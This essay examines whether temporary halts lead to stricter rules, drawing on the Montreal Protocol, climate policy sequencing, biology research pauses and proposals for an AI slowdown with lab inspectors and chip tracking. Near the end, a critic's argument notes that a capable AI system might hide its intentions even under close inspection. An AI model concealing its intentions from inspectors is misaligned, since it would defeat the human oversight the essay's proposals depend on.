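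By 1992 nearly all the main producers had large plants for CFC substitutes, and several worried about weak demand. A DuPont official said that a faster end to CFCs would increase sales of the substitutes. The industry alliance that had once accepted only limits on growth asked EPA to end CFCs in 1996, four years before the London deadline, and the Copenhagen meeting adopted that date.

### Changing the numbers without a new treaty

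The Protocol's own rules also made tightening easier. Governments can change the limits on substances already listed through an adjustment, which binds every member six months after official notice, without ratification. Members try to reach consensus on an adjustment first, but a two-thirds majority can adopt one as a last resort, subject to further conditions. Adding new substances requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

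The London meeting of June 1990 used both procedures. Its adjustments entered into force eight months later, on 7 March 1991, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1991). Its amendment took more than two years, entering into force on 10 August 1992, according to the same office's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993). In the Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* (1991), ministers noted that only the amendment needed their approval.

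The Protocol also requires members to review its controls at least every four years with the help of expert panels, which now cover science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1990 in London* (1990) and *Adjustments agreed in 1992 in Copenhagen* (1992) both cite these assessments as their basis. Supporters of stricter limits did not have to persuade governments to open the question each time, because a review was already due. The panels could also report whether a substitute existed for a particular use, which mattered when an industry claimed it needed more time.

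Other parts of the treaty made it costly to stay out. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* explains that members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, to keep producers from moving there. In 1990 they added a fund to help developing countries comply.

These arrangements have lasted. The survey *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018) credits the Protocol with halting 99% of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals, though an article in E-International Relations argues that the Protocol has had major setbacks since its early successes. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* concludes that recent shifts in US policy will probably damage the climate policy system significantly but not fatally.

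### What drove the tightening

Another explanation for the tightening after 1987 is that evidence of ozone depletion grew more alarming and cheap substitutes for the chemicals responsible were available. These two factors may have caused both the Montreal Protocol and the stricter agreements that followed.

The science did matter. In the mid-1980s, scientists identified a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica that models had not predicted, and it alarmed the public. Germany began to support strong controls in 1986, before any treaty required cuts, and Kelsey accepts that this was because of its green movement, not its industry. In March 1988, NASA and other agencies reported that ozone was declining over much of the Northern Hemisphere, and within two weeks DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Substitutes were not ready, and company officials told the Los Angeles Times, in *Phase-Out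 of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, that replacements for key uses were at least five years away.

In *There's money in the air*, Maxwell and Briscoe emphasise profit. They argue that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that international rules offered DuPont and a few other producers new markets with better returns. They also give weight to the ozone hole and the threat of further US regulation. If they are right, DuPont already had reasons to welcome controls before the first treaty.

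The prospect of regulation came before the investment that made CFC substitutes widely available, so the existence of substitutes can't explain the timing on its own. ICI had identified HFC-134a as promising by 1976 but shelved its programme in the early 1980s when it no longer expected a market. DuPont (1986) stated that research it published in 1980 had already found suitable alternatives for some uses. Companies built commercial plants only after the Montreal Protocol, and HFC-134a was still much more expensive than the CFCs it replaced.

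Kelsey's best evidence against a purely scientific explanation is the difference between countries. British and French officials could read the same research, yet their positions diverged according to what ICI and Atochem had built. This is good evidence that companies influenced governments, but weaker evidence that the Montreal Protocol caused the investment, because ICI may have built its plant after concluding from the same science that stricter rules were coming anyway.

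She also points to methyl bromide, a pesticide that negotiators took up only in 1992. Farmers who used it had not been through earlier rounds of regulation, and they kept the limit to a freeze, despite the public concern and expert panels that had helped bring about limits on CFCs. But when governments first added carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform to the treaty in 1990, they immediately agreed to eliminate both, so a strong limit did not require an earlier round of regulation. Chemical companies may have been able to replace those two more easily, or farmers may have had more political power.

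Most likely, science created the demand for stricter controls and the Montreal Protocol helped governments meet it faster. We can't be much more precise from a single case.

The same investment also made later steps harder. Atochem invested in HCFC-141b and defended HCFCs as necessary in the short term. American companies had invested in HCFCs too, and the United States had many old cooling systems that might need them. In Copenhagen, governments agreed to phase out CFCs by 1996 but allowed HCFCs until 2030. A first measure can thus lead companies to support a second step and then oppose a third.

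Some first measures leave too little behind to help later ones. Kelsey argues that the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which set weak limits on greenhouse gases, did not reshape industry in the United States or China. Green businesses grew at the margins while fossil fuel industries kept growing, so neither country was ready to accept much stricter limits when governments met in 2009.

### Studies of climate policy in sequence

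Economists generally regard a carbon price, which makes emitters pay a tax or buy permits, as the cheapest way to cut emissions. But it is unpopular, and most governments have begun with other policies. Meckling, Sterner and Wagner (2017), in *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, argue that starting this way has political advantages, because early support for clean energy builds industries that favour further action and makes clean technology cheaper. They also warn that companies may capture too much of the money and that countries may become locked into costly policies.

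Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017), in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, offer a more exact account, which they developed for a journal in *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018). They describe four barriers to strict climate policy:

- Cost.
- Opposition from groups that gain from the present arrangement.
- Weak institutions.
- Free riding, in which other places avoid the effort and polluting industries move there.

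In their model, a policy can be only as strict as the most restrictive barrier allows. Suppose that, on an invented scale from 0 to 10, cost would allow a strictness of 4, opposition 6, institutions 7 and free riding 8. The strictest possible policy is then 4. If that policy makes technology cheap enough for cost to allow 9, the next policy can reach only 6, because opposition has become the limit. If the first policy had instead improved institutions from 7 to 9 and left costs unchanged, the next one could still be no stricter than 4.

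Pahle and colleagues say that a researcher who claims an early policy led to a stricter one must show that a barrier existed, that the early policy helped to lower it and that the stricter policy followed as a result. They use Germany and California as examples but admit that these causal links are very hard to establish. They also say that a flawed early policy could become permanent and prevent a better one.

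Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022) made a wider comparison in *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*. They sorted the climate policies of large economies and other major emitters into eight types, such as subsidies, regulations and carbon prices, across six sectors. They then looked at the order in which 15 countries that had adopted a carbon price by 2020 first used each type. Carbon pricing came last in 12 of the 15. If the order were random, it would come last in about two.

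This is strong evidence that countries adopt policies in a certain order, but the reason could be that governments do easy things first. Linsenmeier and colleagues therefore also paired each country that adopted a carbon price with a randomly chosen non-adopter from the same year, and repeated this 1,000 times. They measured the size of each country's climate policy by counting how many of 48 combinations of policy type and sector it had already used. Adopters had used about 11 more on average, a statistically significant difference. Adopters with more policies also tended to start with a higher carbon price, although this result depended more on which countries the sample included.

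Linsenmeier and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect. The difference shrank when they allowed for national characteristics such as income, education and fossil fuel reserves, which suggests that a common cause explains part of it. Governments may also have adopted the earlier policies to prepare for a carbon price they already intended to introduce. The 15 cases are not fully independent, because five of them adopted the same European trading system in the same year. The sample also leaves out Norway, Sweden, Finland, Poland and Denmark, which were among the first countries to price carbon, because the data on their other policies were incomplete.

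They also found that countries that adopted a carbon price more recently tended to have fewer other policies in place when they did so. Cheaper technology and lessons from abroad may have spared these countries some of the preparation that earlier adopters had to do themselves. A country that wants to slow AI later might similarly borrow another country's rules and inspection methods without having had a slowdown of its own.

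The published version of the study, *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* (2022), describes the sequence as a consistent pattern in the data. The sequence's effect on later policy is still uncertain. The political scientist Jessica Green and her co-authors write in *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* (2026) that little is known about how starting with subsidies affects future policies.

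### What an AI slowdown could leave behind

The Montreal Protocol changed companies' interests because its limits were permanent and became stricter on a schedule, so a chemical company could expect to sell a substitute for decades. A six-month pause in AI training would give companies little reason to build a new business around it, since they would expect the old one to resume. They would also still own data centres that earn more when training continues. A lasting rule might change their interests more. For example, if companies could release powerful models only with independently tested safeguards, firms good at building or testing safeguards would gain from the rule and might defend it.

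A short pause is therefore more likely to help through the tools it leaves than through changes in companies' interests. The most important of these tools would let governments check whether companies and other countries are obeying a limit. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. Inspectors could enter offices and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. They could use AI systems to search the records for possible violations, and would not need to control anything.

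To find secret projects, which inspectors inside known companies would miss, the proposal relies on the small number of firms that make advanced chips. Governments would require these firms to hand over production and sales records. Governments would then compare the total with the chips that known projects declare, and use satellite images and electricity data to look for any that are missing.

The proposal comes from people who want to show that a slowdown is possible, and nobody has tried this system against a government determined to cheat. It would also expose trade secrets. According to the commentary, rivals can already steal most of them, but that is unlikely to reassure a company that still has secrets to protect. But if the commentary's central claim is right and inspection needs no new technology, governments can run inspections, not just design them, while development continues.

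Most other tools can also be set up without a slowdown. A legislature can require companies to have independent audits without stopping any work, and companies can admit outside evaluators voluntarily. Governments can also write stopping rules in advance. A useful rule would specify the test that triggers it, the result that counts as dangerous, the person who orders the stop, the work that must stop and the conditions for restarting.

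| Tool | What governments can build without a pause | What they learn only by enforcing a limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inspectors in laboratories | Legal access, trained staff, knowledge of normal work | Whether inspectors catch people who break the limit |
| Computing records | A register of chips and a record of normal use | How companies disguise or move forbidden work |
| Audits | Standards and qualified auditors | How courts settle disputes about what the limit forbids |
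| Stopping rules | Triggers, a decision-maker and conditions for restarting | Whether leaders obey when stopping is expensive |

Some of the tools work better if governments build them before a pause. The Montreal Protocol set its first CFC limits as percentages of 1986 use, so applying them required data on each country's use that year. An inspector who first enters an AI company on the day a pause starts has never seen its ordinary work and may not recognise a disguised training run. A year of inspections with no restrictions in force would give her a baseline.

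Exercises could supply part of the missing experience too. A government could pay a team to hide a small training run and see whether inspectors found it. Companies could practise shutting down a real run for a day to learn how long it takes and what they lose. These exercises would cost far less than a six-month pause, but they wouldn't show whether a company would still cooperate when its main product was delayed and its investors were complaining, and it may take a real limit to find that out.

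The limit could also be milder than a pause. A legislature could cap the computing power that companies use for their own AI research at a level well above what any of them uses today. At first this would slow nobody, but companies would have to report their use and inspectors would have to check it. If the law also allowed officials to lower the cap after a regular expert review, it would have something like the Protocol's adjustment procedure. Courts and companies would probably have settled some disputes about what counts as research before the cap began to constrain anyone.

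Without a pause, governments may still not build these tools, just as ICI shelved HFC-134a when regulation seemed unlikely. Suppose a working inspection system would raise the chance of a later slowdown by ten percentage points. If governments have a 50% chance of building one without an early pause and an 80% chance with one, the pause adds only three points through the inspection system (0.3 × 10). If the chance without a pause is already 75%, it adds half a point. These numbers are invented to illustrate why an early pause shouldn't be credited with the whole value of the tools that come with it.

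The pessimistic model of barriers also applies to inspections. Better inspections will make a later slowdown more likely if governments are holding back because they can't check on one another, but will have much less effect if the main obstacle is opposition from companies or a public that sees no danger.

If the law gives inspectors access to the companies only while the pause lasts, they will lose that access just as development resumes, and within a year or two much of what they know about the companies' systems will be out of date. Legislators who want to use an early pause as preparation would need to make the inspection powers outlast it.

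## Precedent in biology, where researchers have paused repeatedly

Even if a pause leaves no agency or inspectors behind, people remember it, and that can help the next group that wants a pause. Organisers can copy its form, such as a letter in a leading journal and a list of experiments to stop, and hope to earn the same reputation for responsibility as the earlier organisers. They can also cite it when someone objects that scientists will never stop their own work.

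Biologists' pause on recombinant DNA research in the 1970s left both an institution and a precedent. It led the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of biomedical research, to write safety guidelines, and university committees still review experiments under them. In August 2026, NIH (2026) published a draft policy that would replace the guidelines after nearly 50 years, cover all biological hazards and strengthen the committees. The committees would keep meeting even if every biologist forgot the pause, whereas a precedent has no effect until somebody chooses to use it. The flu researchers who stopped work in 2012 borrowed the idea of pausing from the DNA researchers, and to do that they needed only to have heard of the earlier pause.

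### The DNA letter and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. They often used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so a laboratory strain with a dangerous new gene might spread among people. Scientists at a 1973 conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the problem. An eleven-member committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg replied in July 1974 with a public letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*.

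Berg's committee asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee admitted that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile research would suffer. It also planned for the end of the pause by asking NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines and proposing an international meeting early the next year.

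The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. It reports that many scientists protested but all observed the pause. Berg's committee had little precedent to follow. Time's *Doomsday* found the nearest parallel in 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany.

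About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. They decided that the research should resume under strict guidelines, with tighter containment for riskier experiments. The pause lasted seven months if it is counted as ending with that meeting. *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* (Grady, 2012) instead dates the end of the pause to 1976, when NIH issued its guidelines. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) recounts that institutions with NIH money had to comply and that private companies did so voluntarily. NIH began to relax the rules within a few years.

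Some local politicians rejected the scientists' settlement because they did not think scientists should decide the matter alone. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, held public hearings and halted the riskier experiments in the city for several months, so a second slowdown closely followed the first.

### Three halts to dangerous flu research

According to Grady, the next suspension of biomedical research in the United States came in 2012. Two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had made H5N1 bird flu viruses that spread easily between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. In late 2011 the US government recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out key details of the studies because someone could misuse them.

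On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers announced that for 60 days they would not make H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals, or experiment with live viruses that already spread between ferrets (CIDRAP News, *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, 2012). The pause did not cover publication of the two controversial studies. ScienceInsider reported at the time that the organisers had modelled the pause partly on the recombinant DNA moratorium. Fouchier, who regretted the need for a pause, acknowledged that they were also worried the government might stop the work itself.

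The directors of NIH and of the NIH institute that had funded both studies praised the researchers for acting responsibly and said that US agencies would observe the pause too. Researchers then extended the 60-day pause to about a year while governments reviewed laboratory safety. In the summer, according to Casadevall and Shenk (2012), the US government proposed continuing it indefinitely, until people agreed on which experiments scientists should do and how to contain them.

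Almost eight months into the pause on H5N1 transmission research, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012) argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that researchers with their governments' approval should start again, because some countries had met the safety conditions and others were close. The researchers announced the end of the pause in January 2013 in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*. They acknowledged that the work carried risks but argued that the benefits were greater, because a transmissible form of the virus might emerge in nature anyway.

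The U.S. government imposed the next halt in October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories. The White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked scientists already funded for such work to stop voluntarily. The Cambridge Working Group, a group of scientists who had campaigned for limits that summer, had suggested a modern version of the Asilomar process as a starting point. The funding pause lasted until December 2017, when the government replaced it with case-by-case review of risky proposals.

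President Trump ordered a wider halt on 5 May 2025, in the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. He suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at least until officials wrote a new policy, which was due within 120 days. Grant recipients who broke the rules could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Two days later, NIH stopped accepting new applications for such work and said it would suspend existing funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

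Officials approved the new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026), on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It prohibits federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, or substantially risks, any of seven outcomes, such as making a biological agent more transmissible or helping it defeat a vaccine. An independent body will review borderline projects. The 2025 suspension continues until that body exists and agencies have issued their own guidance, which they have 180 days to do. In August, when Cobb (2026) described the policy in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, NIH was therefore still holding up the projects it had flagged in June 2025.

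*New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, by the virologist Wain-Hobson (2026), notes that the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. Scientists had voluntarily stopped this kind of work for a year, resumed it, and eventually lost federal funding for it. The restrictions seem to have escalated, but the White House gave the earlier pauses no credit. Its order refers to Covid-19 and criticises the Biden administration for weak oversight and for funding research in China. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), complains that researchers "have not acknowledged" the potential harm to society. Any reputation for responsibility that the flu researchers had earned in 2012 did not help them here.

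### Calls to halt heritable genome editing

CRISPR, a method of changing DNA at a chosen place, made it much cheaper and easier to edit human embryos. Changes to an embryo can pass to that person's descendants, unlike changes to an adult's blood cells. In January 2015, 18 people, mostly biologists, met in Napa, California, to discuss this. Some of them and other scientists then published two appeals, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*, against using the method in human reproduction. The scientists did not object to laboratory research on the method's safety.

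The link with the 1970s is unusually clear here. Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter, were among the scientists behind the *Science* appeal, and the US National Academies invoked Asilomar when they planned an international summit for that December. Guttinger (2017), in *Trust in Science*, argues that the organisers wanted to show the public that scientists could restrain themselves, which would make outside regulation unnecessary.

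Guttinger doubts that the kind of temporary ban used for research on altered bacteria would work for editing human embryos. Such a ban requires a safe way to study the danger, so that researchers can find out whether to lift it. He gives the example of electronic devices on aircraft, which manufacturers could test for interference on the ground with no passengers aboard. Researchers could similarly study altered bacteria in sealed laboratories. But some effects of editing an embryo may appear only as the child grows up, so testing for them would mean exposing children to the risk.

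In November 2018, at the second international summit on gene editing, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. The first summit had followed the 2015 appeals. The Chinese government then changed its law, and He served three years in prison, according to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025). He has since returned to gene-editing research, without government support.

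The appeals could not stop He Jiankui from editing embryos. The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA had no legal force either, yet everyone observed it. One likely reason is that only a few groups could do the experiments in 1974, and they depended on one another's good opinion. CRISPR put embryo editing within reach of many more people, and one person ignoring the appeals was enough to break the halt. His experiment led to a binding restriction in China, so the failure of a voluntary halt can also produce a stronger one.

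It also led to more appeals. In 2019 several leading scientists proposed a global moratorium in which countries would agree to prohibit pregnancies from edited embryos unless certain conditions were met. Francis Collins, the NIH director who had praised the flu pause, strongly supported the proposal, but stem cell scientists disagreed about it, according to BioEdge's *Scientists split over value of moratorium on editing the human germline*. In May 2025 three organisations representing scientists and companies asked for a ten-year moratorium, according to the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*. Fierce Biotech's *Gene editing leaders call for 10-year suspension of heritable human genome editing* describes this as an extension of the moratorium that scientists proposed after He's experiment.

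The 2025 call has no legal force, as BioNews notes, although its supporters hope to guide national legislatures. They felt they had to repeat it within six months because companies were trying to make heritable editing seem normal, according to ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025). Laboratory work has continued, and in June 2026 ISCT drew attention to experiments in human embryos that corrected some mutations and created others. The moratorium would restrict use but not research, so the technique may be much more tempting when the ten years end.

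### Mirror life, before anyone has made it

Most molecules of life come in one of two mirror-image forms. Natural DNA, for example, is almost all right-handed. A bacterium built entirely from the opposite forms might have few natural predators and could spread widely. In December 2024, nearly 40 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned of this danger and urged researchers not to create such organisms. Their technical report ran to almost 300 pages, according to ZME Science.

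Some of these scientists had worked towards mirror life themselves and given it up. They did not believe anyone was still trying to make mirror bacteria, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. They were therefore asking colleagues not to start, which is much easier than stopping, since nobody yet had a product or a large grant to lose.

Policy experts have suggested that voluntary restraint could lead to law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which "could pave the way" for governments to do more. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the United States begin slow work, such as legislation and treaties, at the same time as quicker measures. Starting both at once is useful because politicians could treat a voluntary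 commitment as a reason to wait.

The US government acted about 19 months after the warning. A footnote in its July 2026 policy includes the creation of mirror organisms in the research the government will not fund. The scientists' warning probably explains the footnote, but the policy came from the dispute over gain-of-function research. A voluntary halt may become a rule fairly quickly when officials are already writing one for another reason.

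### How much precedent explains

| Halt or call | Who began it | Link to an earlier pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists | None in the letter |
| Flu transmission, 2012 | Scientists worried about government action | Partly modelled on the DNA pause |
| US funding pause, 2014 | Government, after safety lapses | Scientists campaigning for limits cited Asilomar |
| Heritable editing, 2015 | Scientists, including two signers of the 1974 letter | Modelled on Asilomar |
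| Heritable editing, 2019 and 2025 | Scientists, later joined by industry | Renewed earlier calls |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Scientists | No clear link |
| US funding suspension, 2025 | The president | None in the order |

The evidence that precedent matters is strongest where scientists restrained themselves, but even there precedent explains the form of their restraint better than the reason for it. In 2012 the threat of government action was reason enough for Fouchier and his colleagues to act. Without the memory of Asilomar, they would probably still have offered some kind of restraint, though it might have been something other than a pause, such as tighter laboratory rules.

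The timing also counts against a strong effect. By Grady's count, the United States went about 36 years after the DNA pause without another, then had three halts to flu and similar research in 13 years. If the DNA pause had made later ones much easier, some would probably have come sooner, while memories were fresh. A common cause, such as new techniques or frightening events, explains the timing better. The 2012 flu pause may have helped bring about the 2014 one, which covered much of the same research, but the safety lapses and the unresolved argument over the experiments could have been enough on their own.

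Governments also drew on sources other than pauses. Wain-Hobson traces most of the seven outcomes in the 2026 policy to the Fink report, a 2004 study of research that terrorists might misuse. The report's list of dangerous experiments was already available when officials needed one.

Still, precedent keeps the idea of a pause respectable, an effect that a count of pauses would miss. In February 2025, 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the 50th anniversary of the conference there and discussed the future of biotechnology, according to *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* in the Los Angeles Review of Books. A commentary carried by the Center for Genetics and Society describes the 1974 moratorium as "unprecedented, but it worked". A young biologist who proposes a pause can expect older colleagues to recognise the idea, and some to admire it.

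### Whether self-regulation took the place of law

Some historians and other scholars of science think the main lesson scientists took from Asilomar was how to keep control of their own rules. J. Benjamin Hurlbut examined the meeting's legacy in *Remembering the Future* (2015). That year, he, Sheila Jasanoff and Krishanu Saha criticised the plans for a gene-editing summit in *CRISPR Democracy*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

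They argue that the scientists at Asilomar chose which risks to consider. The participants concentrated on accidental escapes from laboratories, which scientists knew how to prevent. They excluded ethics and biological weapons from the agenda and did not consider the deliberate release of modified organisms, such as crops. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy and "were making it in private". For many American biologists, the three write, self-regulation was a tactic for avoiding early legislation, and it worked. Members of Congress proposed several bills on recombinant DNA research in the late 1970s, but none passed.

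If they are right, a voluntary pause can take the place of a compulsory one. But it is hard to know what would have happened without the 1974 letter, because the alarm that led politicians to propose laws came partly from the letter. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) recalls that Berg was asked whether he regretted speaking out, given the threats of regulation and the public outcry that followed. If he had kept quiet, Congress might never have considered a law. The scientists may have created a demand for regulation and then satisfied enough of it to prevent legislation.

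Self-regulation did not settle the matter permanently, either. Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut point out that scientists had to keep adding oversight to retain public trust. NIH put public representatives on its DNA committee, and stem cell researchers later accepted new review committees at their institutions to avoid oversight by Congress. Both measures went further than what scientists had offered before but stopped short of legislation.

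Critics of Asilomar cite the dispute over genetically modified crops as their main example of what it left out. Protesters destroyed trial plots, consumers organised boycotts and some countries restricted imports. So a narrow first measure may have contributed to wider restrictions later by leaving people feeling that nobody had consulted them. It can't have been the only cause, since many protesters also objected to other things, such as the power of seed companies.

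*Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that Asilomar's approach may protect scientists' independence for a while but has ultimately "engendered reactive distrust". About three months later, the White House imposed its suspension and complained about researchers who would not admit the dangers of their work. This fits Hurlbut's account, but the order relies much more on Covid-19 than on any failure of self-regulation, and an administration that blames a laboratory accident for the pandemic would have had reason to act whatever scientists had done in 1975.

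### What relaxing the rules did to later warnings

The fears behind the DNA pause now seem exaggerated, but this mostly did not discredit later warnings among biologists. Sceptics of an early AI pause fear that a false alarm would make people dismiss later ones. The microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall write that the worries expressed at Asilomar appear "greatly overstated", but in the same article they call the episode a success story and a precedent for new challenges. They can hold both views because the pause was short, the rules loosened as evidence came in, and the field went on to produce human insulin and vaccines.

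Scientists therefore had reason to think that pausing was safe. In *The Lessons of Asilomar and the H5N1 "Affair"* (2012), Stanley Falkow, a microbiologist who had lived through the DNA pause, compared it with the flu pause. He saw Asilomar as a precedent for ending a pause as much as for starting one. According to Infection Control Today, he concluded that the flu research should go ahead once scientists had worked with the public on common guidelines.

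A pause that drags on may make later pauses less likely. In January 2012 Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the flu studies, said that researchers were worried about an open-ended moratorium. They agreed to 60 days, and the government then proposed extending the pause indefinitely. Scientists who remember this might reasonably hesitate before volunteering again, although nobody can tell how many did.

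Some people also saw drawbacks to the DNA pause from the start. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how the virologist Francis Black warned at an earlier Asilomar meeting, in 1973, that safety precautions would reduce the number of research grants and delay progress against cancer. The 1974 pause owes its good reputation largely to biologists whose field flourished afterwards. Patients who might have benefited from faster research had less chance to describe what they lost.

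### Where AI differs

The March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems cited human germline modification and gain-of-function research as examples of technologies that society had already paused. These precedents show that people can stop promising research, but AI mostly lacks the conditions that helped biologists do so.

Katja Grace, who studied Asilomar for an AI safety institute, lists commercial involvement, the size of the field and the threat of legislation as circumstances to consider. In 1974 there was little commercial involvement. Herbert Boyer, one of the letter's eleven signers, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, after the pause had ended. A pause on frontier AI would interrupt companies that already have large revenues and whose investors expect more. Biotechnology companies did support the 2025 call for a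 moratorium on heritable editing, but their main business is treating existing patients, and a scandal over edited babies could damage it. AI companies may similarly support a halt to something they do not plan to sell.

The scope of a pause also matters. Berg's committee asked for a pause on two types of experiment, and most molecular biologists could carry on with their work. The flu researchers likewise stopped one line of research. In AI, the training runs that most worry people are often the ones that produce a company's next main product. A narrower pause, such as one on giving models control of their own training, would be closer to the biological cases.

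Biologists also had funders who could effectively veto their research. NIH had paid for both ferret studies and could make its guidelines a condition of grants. The leading AI companies have no comparable funder and raise their money from many investors and customers. Governments could restrict the supply of chips, but that would take new rules and inspections, whereas NIH needed only to change the terms of its grants.

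The biologists who paused their work in 1974 and 2012 belonged to one profession. They published in the same journals, reviewed one another's grant applications and could expect colleagues to notice if they cheated. AI researchers also share a profession to some extent, and employees of rival companies have signed open letters together, but executives decide whether to stop, and they answer to different investors and sometimes to rival governments. Agreement should be easier among the few companies at the frontier than it was among dozens of laboratories, but each company has more to gain than a laboratory did by continuing while the others stop.

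Even in biology, a funding ban does not reach work that companies or private donors pay for. The US government acknowledges in its 2026 policy that it would therefore need a new statute to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research. Frontier AI work is mostly privately funded, so a government that wanted to copy the pauses in biology would need either the companies' consent or a law from the start.

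## Temporary halts that are renewed and those that lapse

Some temporary halts have outlasted their terms by decades, while others have ended within months. The flu researchers who agreed in January 2012 to stop work for 60 days did not start again for a year.

### Why a halt can continue without fresh support

Sometimes a halt continues because nobody has the power or the will to end it. Its chance of continuing can therefore depend heavily on what happens by default when decision-makers disagree. Suppose that two chambers of a parliament and a president each independently have a 60% chance of wanting a halt to continue. If the halt expires unless all three renew it, the chance that it continues is 0.6³, or about 22%. If it continues unless all three agree to lift it, the chance that they lift it is 0.4³, or about 6%, so it continues about 94% of the time.

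A halt can also weaken its opponents. Companies that can't sell a product close the division that made it, and its engineers find other work. After several years, there may be few people left with a strong interest in lifting the halt and little money to lobby for it.

Officials also take a personal risk when they lift a halt, because if harm follows, journalists can name the victims and the person who signed the order. Officials risk less by extending a halt without good reason, since the people who lose out never learn which cheaper or better product they missed.

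### Powers that recede only part of the way

The economist Robert Higgs described a broader kind of persistence, which he called a ratchet, in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the growth of the US government. He argued that the government takes new powers over the economy in a war or depression. When the crisis ends, it gives up some of them but keeps more than it would have had if its earlier growth had continued.

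The ratchet effect is only the growth beyond what the earlier trend would have produced. Suppose a government controls 10 industries before a war, 50 during it and 18 afterwards. If it would have controlled 13 by then without the war, the ratchet accounts for five of the 18.

A legal power can also outlast the measure it was created for. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 for the First World War, and President Roosevelt cited it in March 1933 when he closed every bank in the country for several days. An AI pause that ended on time might likewise leave later governments with the power to stop training runs.

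Higgs did not think a crisis alone was enough to expand government. The US government took few new powers in the depression of the 1890s, and he attributed this largely to what officials then believed about the proper role of government. Such beliefs could cause several later measures even if no measure influenced the next. But Higgs also thought that living under controls changed people's beliefs, and in that way the first measure would affect the next.

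### The fear that a brief AI pause would never end

In the 2023 debate over an AI pause, one critic argued that a pause meant to be brief could become indefinite. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose legal limits, with no fixed end date, that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments might do this by openly imposing an indefinite ban, repeatedly extending a temporary pause, or setting rules so strict that they amounted to a ban.

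He expected governments to extend a temporary pause by default, because any condition for ending it would be hard to satisfy. A capable AI system might hide its intentions even under close inspection. If companies had to prove that their systems were safe, they would probably fail in six months and might fail for decades. Officials who expected a sudden jump in capability as companies caught up after the pause would also have a reason to extend it, which would make the jump bigger. People with other motives, such as workers afraid of losing their jobs, might also defend the pause.

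Some supporters of a moratorium replied that they wanted strong, lasting restrictions on dangerous systems. Governments could still permit particular kinds of AI as researchers learned to make them safe. In answering the objection that a long halt would be bad, these supporters conceded that a halt might be long.

The critic also divided past moratoriums into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became lasting bans. He put the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 in the second group because a treaty banned tests above ground in 1963. But the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States followed within weeks, so the treaty was a new agreement reached after the moratorium had failed.

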